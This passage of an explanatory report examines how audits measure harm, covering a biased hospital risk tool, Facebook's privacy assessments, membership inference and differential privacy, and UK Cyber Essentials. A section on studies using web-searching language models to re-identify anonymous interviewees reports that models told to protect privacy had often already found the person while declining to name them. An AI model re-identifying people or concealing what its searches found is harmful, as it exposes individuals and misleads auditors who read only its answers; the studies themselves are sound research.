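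An auditor who compares Anna's and Beth's predictions with their bills will find no errors and pass the tool, but one who judges it by its stated purpose of finding patients with complex health needs will fail it. For the real tool, a suitable criterion might have been that Black and white patients at the enrolment threshold should differ by no more than 0.25 chronic conditions on average; the actual difference was one condition.

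### Changing the target

The study's most quoted result is that the share of patients above the automatic threshold who are Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were gone. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that the hospital could not have known about when it calculated the scores. It also never replaced a healthy white patient with a sicker white one, so it does not show which patients would be selected if everyone were ranked by illness.

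A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Model's target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
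|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the highest-ranked patients. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy could reasonably have chosen any of the three.

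Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 privately insured patients across the country. After adjusting for risk score, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the maker then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias, since little else had changed. The test used existing data, so it did not show how many more Black patients would enrol or whether their health would improve.

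The study showed a hazard, which was that the hospital's ranking put some sicker patients behind healthier ones. It did not measure harm, because it did not check whether the patients who missed out had more heart attacks or hospital stays as a result. Earlier research links blood pressure and blood sugar gaps as large as those in the study to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Those figures indicate how ill the Black patients were, but not how much the programme would have helped them. A hospital could measure that benefit by enrolling some eligible patients at random and comparing them with the rest.

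### What vendors and regulators did next

The study did not name the tool, but New York's financial services and health departments identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made it. They sent the letter on 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the departments told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. No outcome of the investigation appears to be public.

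UnitedHealth welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports. The model did predict cost well, but the regulators had not asked about that. The company also said that the score was one of many factors, the most important being a doctor's knowledge of the patient. This was a better argument, because doctors did have a say in who joined the programme, but the enrolment data suggest that they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at the rate it enrolled people from that band, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health, the share would have been 29.2%.

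According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues planned to work with the tool's maker on a future version and offered other organisations free help removing bias. Most of these tools are proprietary, so it is hard to tell how many vendors have since changed what their tools predict. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity.

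KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from formulas that use a patient's race. That reform would not have changed the cost tool, which already left race out.

A federal rule published in the Federal Register (2024) prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programmes covered by the Affordable Care Act. The term includes tools for risk prediction and the "allocation of resources", as Fierce Healthcare noted. A court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the rest remains in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*. The rule sets no numerical test, so each hospital must decide whether to check a tool against cost, illness or something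 else.

Hospitals will soon have less information for that decision. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, its known risks and how its developer validated it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. A buyer might have spotted the mismatch after reading that a tool was meant to find patients with complex needs but had been validated against total cost.

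In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal body that certifies this software, dropped the requirement. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the government expects the wider package of cuts to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Most of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, a hospital that wants this information may have to get it through its contract with the vendor. Runquist provides sample clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before buying it.

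### Should auditors question the objective?

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, a Tech Policy Press article, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the hospital case to argue that audits often start too late. If an institution has already chosen what its system should predict, an audit may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to ask who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They answer the objection that auditors should not make policy by arguing that the choice of objective is already a policy choice, and that an audit would only make it visible and assign responsibility for it.

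Their first question fits this case well, because answering it would have required someone to explain why cost was a good substitute for need. But the use of cost was already known. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. The industry lacked a comparison with illness, broken down by race. Asking who chose the objective would have helped only if somebody had then made that comparison. Ragnedda and Ruiu also attribute the rise to 46.5% to a better target, but that figure came from the swapping simulation, and training a model on illness gave 26.7%.

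What the objective should have been is also debatable. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the bias to the choice between cutting costs and widening access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since these programmes exist partly to save money. But total cost was probably the wrong target, because care management mainly works by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on services such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about savings would therefore have done better to predict avoidable costs, which would also have raised the share of Black patients in the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

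Hospital records are also an imperfect measure of need. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that a recorded diagnosis may depend on a clinician's judgement and resources as well as on the disease, and that a proxy for health may measure access to care instead. If Beth skips so many appointments that nobody diagnoses her kidney disease, her record will show three illnesses instead of four, and a tool that ranks patients by recorded illness will still put her behind Anna. An auditor cannot solve this by using only the most complete records, because doing so can introduce racial bias, as Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) report in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*.

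*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible prediction targets for signs of bias, and tests it on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions with data from only 1,024 patients. A hospital could run this check before committing to a tool, but the method can only compare outcomes that somebody has recorded.

The objection weakens the proposed remedy more than the original finding. Blood tests, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, though a hospital has results only for the people it tested. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients than in white patients, the real gap at the enrolment threshold was wider than the recorded averages of 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients.

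## Privacy assessments of Facebook and privacy tests on AI models

Privacy auditors rarely have anything comparable to the blood tests and bills that Obermeyer and colleagues could use to check a hospital's scores. People whose data leaks often never find out, and someone who loses a job because of a leak can seldom prove the connection. Some auditors therefore check whether a company has privacy procedures and follows them, as the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) did at Facebook. Others attack an AI model and measure how much it reveals about the people in its training data.

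### A clean report for Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy enforcer, that it had deceived users about how much of their information outside apps could see. The settlement required an independent assessment of Facebook's privacy practices every two years. David Vladeck, who then ran consumer protection at the FTC, expected auditors to check that companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy" (Gray, 2018, *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*).

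PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". The public knows this because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law. More than half of the 54 pages were blacked out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018).

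During those two years, Facebook knew that an outsider had broken its rules on a large scale. A psychology professor had built a quiz app that collected data about its nearly 300,000 users and their Facebook friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. As many as 87 million people were affected, or about 290 for each person who used the app. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019) alleges that Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015 but kept describing such misuse to investors as a mere possibility. Facebook settled without admitting or denying this. The professor collected the data in 2014 and 2015, partly during the previous assessment period, but Facebook discovered the misuse in the period that PwC passed. The Los Angeles Times could not tell from the redacted report whether Facebook had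 told PwC.

The opinion's basis was also narrower than its best-known phrase suggests. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes the whole sentence, which ends "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Facebook's managers had therefore written the criteria, as managers do for many security reports. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. Gray calls this kind of assessment circular because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it based on that assertion.

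That is a little unfair to PwC, which did test whether the controls worked as described. But a control can work as described and still miss the harm. Suppose one control requires staff to review every outside developer's application. An assessor could sample 50 applications, find a completed review for each and pass the control without learning what any developer later did with the data. To find a case like Cambridge Analytica, the assessor would have had to follow users' data after it left Facebook. Gray lists the failure to map such data flows among the main weaknesses of these assessments.

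Google's case was similar. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC gave Google a clean report in 2012, while the FTC sued the company over its privacy practices after the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. No assessment prompted the FTC to act in either case. Vladeck told MLex that the agency would probably write the orders differently now.

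### The verdict reversed

In its next report on Facebook, for the two years to February 2019, PwC reached the opposite conclusion. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete its work, but said it would otherwise have found that the controls "were not operating with sufficient effectiveness". It criticised how Facebook authorised outside developers and handled incidents such as third parties misusing data.

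Between the two reports, newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica and the FTC reopened its investigation. Facebook's controls may have worsened, but it seems more likely that PwC looked harder, because the faults it described in 2019 are the kind that the Cambridge Analytica case had already revealed in 2015.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. That order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), requires the assessor to name the specific evidence behind each finding, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews, and to explain why it is sufficient. No finding may rely primarily on what management says. The FTC also wrote much of the required privacy programme into the order, so Facebook no longer has full freedom to set its own criteria. Facebook still chooses the assessor, but the FTC and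 a committee of independent directors must approve the choice.

Another clause addresses Facebook's failure to report the Cambridge Analytica misuse in 2015. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must tell both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Under that rule, PwC would have learned of the misuse long before it signed its 2017 opinion. The new order also covers WhatsApp, whereas PwC had left out businesses that Facebook owned but ran independently.

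The consulting firm Protiviti did the first assessment under the new order, for the six months to April 2021. Its 230-page report found "gaps and weaknesses" that would need substantial further work, according to MLex. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. Both accounts may be right. Protiviti's report is more credible than PwC's of 2017 because the assessor had to collect its own evidence, but it still evaluates the privacy programme rather than what happened to users. The incident reports come closer to measuring harm because each must state how many users were affected. If those numbers fell as the assessors' findings improved, the FTC would have some evidence that the assessments measure something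 users care about.

### What a model reveals about its training data

Auditors can measure something more exact in AI models. A model often fits the examples it was trained on better than examples it has never seen. An attacker who has someone's record can therefore feed it to the model and guess from the confidence of the answer whether the record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, correctly guessing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

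Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that an attacker using membership inference must already have a record to test, and that learning it was in the training data usually does little damage by itself. Auditors mostly use membership inference as a proxy for more serious leaks. It is popular partly because it is easy to define and measure.

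Developers can limit these attacks in advance with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that no one person's data makes much difference to the result. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of its patients have HIV, and an attacker knows the status of every patient except Carol. The true count is 101 if she has HIV and 100 if she doesn't, so publishing it would give her away. The clinic instead adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, whose width it sets as follows:

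width of the noise = the most one person can change the result ÷ ε

One patient can change the count by at most 1, so with ε (epsilon) set to 1 the width is also 1. The attacker guesses that Carol has HIV whenever the published number is at least 101. The attacker makes this guess 50% of the time if she has it and about 18% of the time if she does not. The first probability is e¹ (about 2.72) times the second. No other way of guessing from the published number would give the attacker a higher ratio.

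The general definition requires the same of any randomised procedure M. For every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set A of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

Here ε measures the privacy loss, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. For an AI model, M is the training process and its output is the finished model. Now let A be all the outputs that would lead an attacker to say that a certain person's record was in the data. If it was, the probability of landing in A is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real members it flags. If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The definition then becomes a limit on the attack:

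TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows what this means for an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1%, with δ close to zero.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit because the rate can't exceed 100%. The 99.97% comes from a second inequality, which *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) also derives from the definition. Quadrupling ε from 1 to 4 allows the attacker to find twenty times as many members.

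How much this matters to patients also depends on how rare they are. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 attend the HIV clinic, an attack with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag 99 others. At ε = 1, the attack can correctly flag at most about 3 patients, so nearly everyone on the attacker's list is there by mistake. At ε = 4, it could correctly flag 55, and a name on the list would be strong evidence of a diagnosis.

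### Using attacks to test a privacy claim

The limit also works in reverse. If an auditor's attack does better than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest ε that fits the results:

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) ÷ FPR]

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1. The auditor runs the training process 1,000 times with a certain record and 1,000 times without it, then attacks each of the resulting models. The attack flags 200 of the models trained with the record and 10 of the others, a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. Ignoring δ, the estimate of ε is ln 20, or about 3.0. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate could be as low as 17.6% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, which still puts ε at about 2.3 or more, too high for the vendor's claim to hold.

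A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because someone else may have a better attack. Suri and colleagues show that, for models trained by the usual method, the best possible attack needs access to the model's internal parameters. Their attack, which uses those parameters, beat earlier ones in simple settings. An auditor who can only send queries to a model may therefore report a low success rate that an insider could easily exceed.

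The number of runs also limits what a test can prove. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without a false alarm show only that the false positive rate is below about 0.3%, so even a perfect attack could prove only that ε is at least ln(1 ÷ 0.003), or about 5.8. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 9,000 runs without the record, which is infeasible for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Researchers have found methods that need fewer runs, but testing a complicated system from the outside remains expensive.

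Looking inside the software can take fewer resources. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) ran programs on pairs of datasets that differed in one person's data, using identical random noise for both. Any difference in a part of the program that was not supposed to depend on the data exposed a leak. They also checked whether one person could change a result by more than the programmer had declared. They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that undermined the promised privacy guarantees.

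A small mistake of this kind can greatly weaken the privacy guarantee. If the clinic's programmer assumes that each patient appears once in the database, but Carol appears in ten rows, removing her could change the count by 10 instead of 1. With the same noise as before, the real ε would be 10 rather than 1. The published ε would be correct for the design but not for the program.

### People who were never in the training data

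Even a perfect implementation leaves a person at roughly the same risk as if their data had been left out, which is why Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe the guarantee as relative. That risk may already be high. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models can infer a person's location, occupation and income from what they write. For example, a woman who complains online about being startled by the one o'clock gun probably lives in Edinburgh. A model can infer this from general knowledge of Scotland without having trained on anything she wrote, so a membership test would show no leak.

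Language models can also help identify the people behind anonymous text. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026) and Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) each gave some of the 125 interviews with scientists to models that could search the web. Wen and Li later tested the whole collection.

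| Study | Interviews tested | Result | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 in which a scientist mentioned published work | 6 linked to specific publications | Compared interviews and publications by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 in which a scientist discussed past research | 9 judged correct, 2 judged wrong, 22 without an answer | Compared interviews and academic profiles by hand |
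| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 matches (3.4%) | Mostly by requiring the same name in at least three of four runs |

The rates of about a quarter in the two smaller studies apply to interviews the researchers had picked as promising. Li's 6 matches are about 5% of all the scientists, and some of them narrow the search to a paper's authors without showing which one gave the interview. None of the researchers had a list of the real participants, so even a name that came up in every run could be wrong.

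To get around this, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people whose names they knew. Human judges could not tell them from real interviews. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. When the six strongest set-ups with web search were highly confident, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard most of the mistakes without checking them. Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web.

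These rates are probably much higher than an ordinary interviewee would face. All 822 people had discussed themselves publicly online, and the interviews drew on web pages that a search could find. The models did far better on professors, whose publications are easy to look up, than on actors. But because the identities are known, these interviews test defences much better than the real ones do. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the person, and masked the names of people, places and organisations with a standard tool. At least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of them, because a job, a project and a date can single somebody out without any names.

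Telling the models to protect privacy worked better, cutting the average success rate on the same interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model declined to name anyone, its searches had already found the right name, which an auditor who read only the final answers would have missed. Anyone running their own copy of an open model can also leave the instruction out.

None of these studies measured harm. Li writes that if the scientists' names came out, colleagues might read criticism of themselves and journals might question papers written with AI. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that removing details was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed" to them, which most people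 would take as a promise.

A publisher could test such a promise before release if it or its recruiter knew who took part. It could state that none of five specified models with web search will correctly name a participant, and then run the attack on its own transcripts. Zero correct names in 1,250 interviews would support a claim that the rate of correct naming is below 0.24% for those models. The publisher would have to repeat the test as attacks improve, because it could not recall the released text. On the 143 interviews without masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, succeeded 42% of the time with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, succeeded 95% of the time at its highest reasoning setting.

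Defenders of differential privacy can reasonably say that none of this counts against it. It was designed to limit what an analysis reveals because of one person's data, and unlike masking names, it does so whatever else the attacker knows or finds out later. The limit is also for the worst case, so a model with ε = 8 may resist every attack tried so far. The mistake is to shorten "differentially private" to "private" in a brochure or an audit report. A buyer should at least ask what ε is and whether the guarantee covers everything a person contributed or only a single record.

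### The European test for an anonymous model

European data protection rules do not apply to anonymous information, so regulators must classify an AI model as either anonymous or not. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

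This test is broader than membership inference, which the Board lists among the attacks a developer should test for, along with attempts to reconstruct training data. But both concern people whose data went into the model. A model could pass the test and still be very good at identifying the author of an anonymous interview. Anyone who used it this way would be handling personal data and could break the law, but the model's anonymous status would not protect the author.

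The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made it clearer that whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, it held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. Wen and Li's results suggest that fewer recipients of detailed text will be able to say truthfully that they cannot identify the people it describes.

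The Board gives no number for "insignificant", so a developer and a regulator could disagree about the same attack results. They could settle part of the question in advance by agreeing, for example, that no attack should find more than 5% of the people in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%. An ε of ln 5, or about 1.6, would guarantee that limit if δ were close to zero. An auditor could then check the software for errors and test whether the best available attacks exceed the limit.

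## Security certificates and losses from cyberattacks

Harm from cyberattacks is better recorded than harm from privacy leaks, because a firm that can't trade for a week notices and may claim on its insurance. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that organisations have five basic kinds of protection. Officials cite insurance data as proof that the scheme works, since certified organisations make 92% fewer claims in those data. Certified firms probably suffer fewer attacks, but the figure is weak evidence of how much the certificate itself achieves.

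### Five controls for common attacks

According to *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the scheme began when industry asked GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that the NCSC is part of, which security controls really mattered. GCHQ had been investigating attacks on several large organisations and judged that five controls would have stopped them from progressing. The designers then defined the attacker they wanted to stop (their threat model) as someone attacking over the internet with publicly known tools. When other experts suggested more controls, the designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that attacker.

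The table summarizes the current requirements, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), and gives an example of what each control is meant to stop.

| Control | Main requirements | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block unauthenticated incoming connections by default | A stranger connects directly to an office server |
| Secure configuration | Change default passwords; remove unneeded accounts and software | A stranger logs in with the factory password |
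| Security update management | Install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of release | A criminal uses a flaw that became public last month |
| User access control | Limit each account's powers; require a second proof of identity for cloud services | A criminal logs in with a stolen password |
| Malware protection | Run anti-malware software or allow only approved programs | An employee opens an infected attachment |

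The threat model also limits what a certificate covers. It leaves out an employee who copies the customer list and a foreign intelligence service that uses a flaw nobody else has found. The requirements exclude attacks that only work within range of a wireless device. They also exclude the custom-built parts of web applications, so a shop could hold a certificate while its custom-built checkout page leaks card numbers.

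The NCSC strongly recommends backups but doesn't require them. If criminals encrypt the files of two certified firms, the one with a backup from the night before may reopen within days, while the one without a backup may lose years of records. In Srivastava's formula, the five controls mostly reduce the probability of a failure, and backups reduce the severity of the harm.

The government has sometimes claimed more for Cyber Essentials than the scheme's threat model supports. On its overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, it promises help against "almost all cyber threats", but the threat model covers only internet attacks that use publicly available tools.

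### What an assessor checks

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation answers questions about its systems, a director or board member signs a declaration, and an assessor from a licensed company reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's devices. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them* (Hinton, 2026) reports 47,661 basic certificates and 15,646 Plus certificates in the year to August 2026. Nearly three-quarters of recent basic certificates were renewals (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*). The UK has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, so fewer than one in a hundred holds a certificate.

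According to the NCSC, only 1.1% of applicants fail. Perhaps most applicants fix their faults before they apply, which is the purpose of the scheme. But a questionnaire may also miss faults that a test would find, and even the Plus test had a loophole. *Important Update* (2026), published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, reports that a few organisations had installed missing updates only on the devices in the assessor's sample.

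Suppose a firm has 200 laptops, none of them up to date, and the assessor tests 10. Under the old procedure, the firm could update those 10, pass the retest and leave the other 190 out of date. Since late April 2026, the assessor has had to recheck the original 10 and also test a new random sample. A firm that fails again also loses its basic certificate. Applicants now also fail automatically if they miss the 14-day deadline for fixing serious flaws or don't use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on a cloud service that offers it.

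Although the certificate lasts a year, the assessment applies only to the date of issue. The director must promise that the organisation will keep meeting the requirements, but nobody checks again until renewal.

### What the insurance figures compare

The government first reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the consultancy Pye Tait carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, traces this figure to claims from 2022. The figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. This is better than comparing all insured firms, because policies differ in what they cover.

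By 2024 the figure had become 92%. That year's annual review by the NCSC (2024) and a minister's speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, cited it as proof that the scheme worked. Muncaster reports that the government was still using it in September 2026. The NCSC's 2026 annual review, published in November, does not mention insurance.

The NCSC's brochure gives the percentage without the number of claims behind it. If 10,000 certified firms made 2 claims and 10,000 uncertified firms made 25, the reduction would be 92%, but the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 98%. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the estimate would be too imprecise to report to the nearest percentage point.

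Claims are also only a proxy for losses. Organisations in the UK with a turnover under £20 million can get insurance with their certificate if the certificate covers the whole organisation, but IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* puts the total limit at £25,000. A firm that loses £25,000 and one that loses £500,000 could each make one claim for the same amount. Assured (2025), a trade publication, cites a government finding that policyholders rarely claim even when eligible, partly because of concerns about cost.

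The number and size of claims can move in opposite directions. *Fewer claims, bigger bills* (Heaton, 2026) summarises a report by the insurer Chubb. Chubb received fewer claims in Europe in 2025, but the average claim from a mid-sized company in the UK and Europe rose by 34%. If the number of claims from these companies had fallen by 20%, Chubb's total bill for them would still have risen by about 7% (0.8 × 1.34 ≈ 1.07). Small businesses claimed more often, and their average claim rose from about $51,000 to $83,000.

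Other losses never reach an insurer. The car maker Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from a cyberattack in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the whole UK at £1.9 billion, and one haulage company lost £390,000 in the first month, as Hinton recounts. Jaguar Land Rover had reportedly not finished buying its cyber insurance, so a count of insurance claims might not have included the attack on the company itself.

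### Would careful firms have fewer claims anyway?

A bigger problem is that organisations choose whether to certify. Suppose there are 1,000 careful firms, of which 1% make a claim each year, and 1,000 careless firms, of which 10% do. Suppose also that 900 of the careful firms and 100 of the careless ones get a certificate, and that certification doesn't change any firm's security.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims |
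|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Uncertified | 100 | 900 | 1 + 90 = 91 |

The certified group makes 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the government's first figure, although the certificate has done nothing.

Real certificates are probably more useful than this. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities originating from the internet, and none were mitigated without them. This is good evidence that the controls work when a firm applies them, but a firm can apply them without a certificate. Certified organisations told Pye Tait that they would very probably have applied them anyway, and the evaluation acknowledges that these organisations may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". The evaluation also points to possible overconfidence, since organisations that had never been certified rated their own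 understanding almost as highly as certified ones did.

For 35% of firms, the main reason for first getting certified was that government contracts required it, which was the most common answer. These firms had less choice about getting certified, so an analyst could compare their claims before and after the requirement. However, firms that bid for government work may differ from others in size and in how attractive they are to attackers.

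St James's Place, a pensions and investment company, is a more useful case because it asked its whole network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, so careful firms could not simply have volunteered while careless ones stayed out. In the NCSC's brochure, its divisional director of cyber security reports that security incidents fell by around 80%. But without a similar uncertified network for comparison, nobody can tell how much incidents would have fallen anyway, including from any other protections St James's Place introduced at the same time.

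Ministers have been more confident about the scheme's benefits for supply chains than the evidence allows. According to the 2024 speech, organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certified organisations said they had noticed fewer such incidents since using the scheme to manage supply chain risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

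The government could now run a randomised experiment on certification. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount on certification for small and medium-sized businesses in November. Large companies that have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge can also refer groups of smaller suppliers for free certification. If the government chose at random which suppliers to invite this year and which to invite next year, careful and careless firms would be spread evenly between the two groups.

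The analyst should compare everyone invited with everyone still waiting, including the firms that ignored the invitation. The effect of a certificate is then:

effect = difference in incident rates ÷ difference in certification rates

Suppose each group has 5,000 firms. Among the invited firms, 40% certify and 8.2% suffer a serious incident. Among the waiting firms, 10% certify and 10% suffer one. The invitation therefore raises certification by 30 percentage points and lowers the incident rate by 1.8 points. Dividing 1.8 by 0.30 gives an estimate that certification lowers the incident rate by 6 points among firms that certify because of the invitation. The 95% interval is about 2 to 10 points.

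This calculation assumes that the invitation helps only by getting firms certified. But some suppliers will also get a free security adviser, whose help could prevent attacks even at a firm that never finishes the process. The researchers would have to offer the adviser to both groups or count the adviser's help as part of the treatment. They would also need a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on how alert a firm is, because 64% of certified organisations think certification helps them recognise a common attack. Days of lost trading would be a better measure than the number of attacks noticed.

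Insurers could help separate the effects of individual controls, since they already ask applicants about measures such as multi-factor authentication. But a firm that uses multi-factor authentication probably also installs updates promptly and keeps backups, so simply ranking controls by the claims of firms that use them would attribute to each control some of the effect of the others.

Insurers also have a commercial interest in the results. Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's think tank, argues that insurers improve their customers' security, citing a 2024 survey in which nearly all buyers of cyber insurance had also invested in their defences. Firms may have invested because an insurer asked them to, but they may instead have bought insurance because they were already worried about attacks. But insurers lose money if they lower premiums for useless security controls, which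 is a reason to trust their claims data more than their marketing.

### SOC 2 reports and severity scores

Technology companies, including many that sell AI, often show business customers a SOC 2 report instead. An accounting firm writes it using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria are general, so the company's managers describe the system, set its boundaries and choose the controls they think will meet the criteria. The accounting firm then gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

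The managers' role resembles Facebook's in its privacy assessments, except that SOC 2 has outside criteria. One vendor could commit to installing urgent fixes within 14 days and another within 45, and both could receive clean reports if their auditors considered the controls suitable. A customer who knows only that each vendor "has SOC 2" would miss the difference. SOC 2 can be stronger than Cyber Essentials in one respect, because the auditor for a "Type 2" report tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, whereas a Cyber Essentials assessor checks compliance on a single date.

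Severity scores are another common measure of security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each software flaw a base score from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more triggers the 14-day rule in Cyber Essentials. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the software that contains it, the score is:

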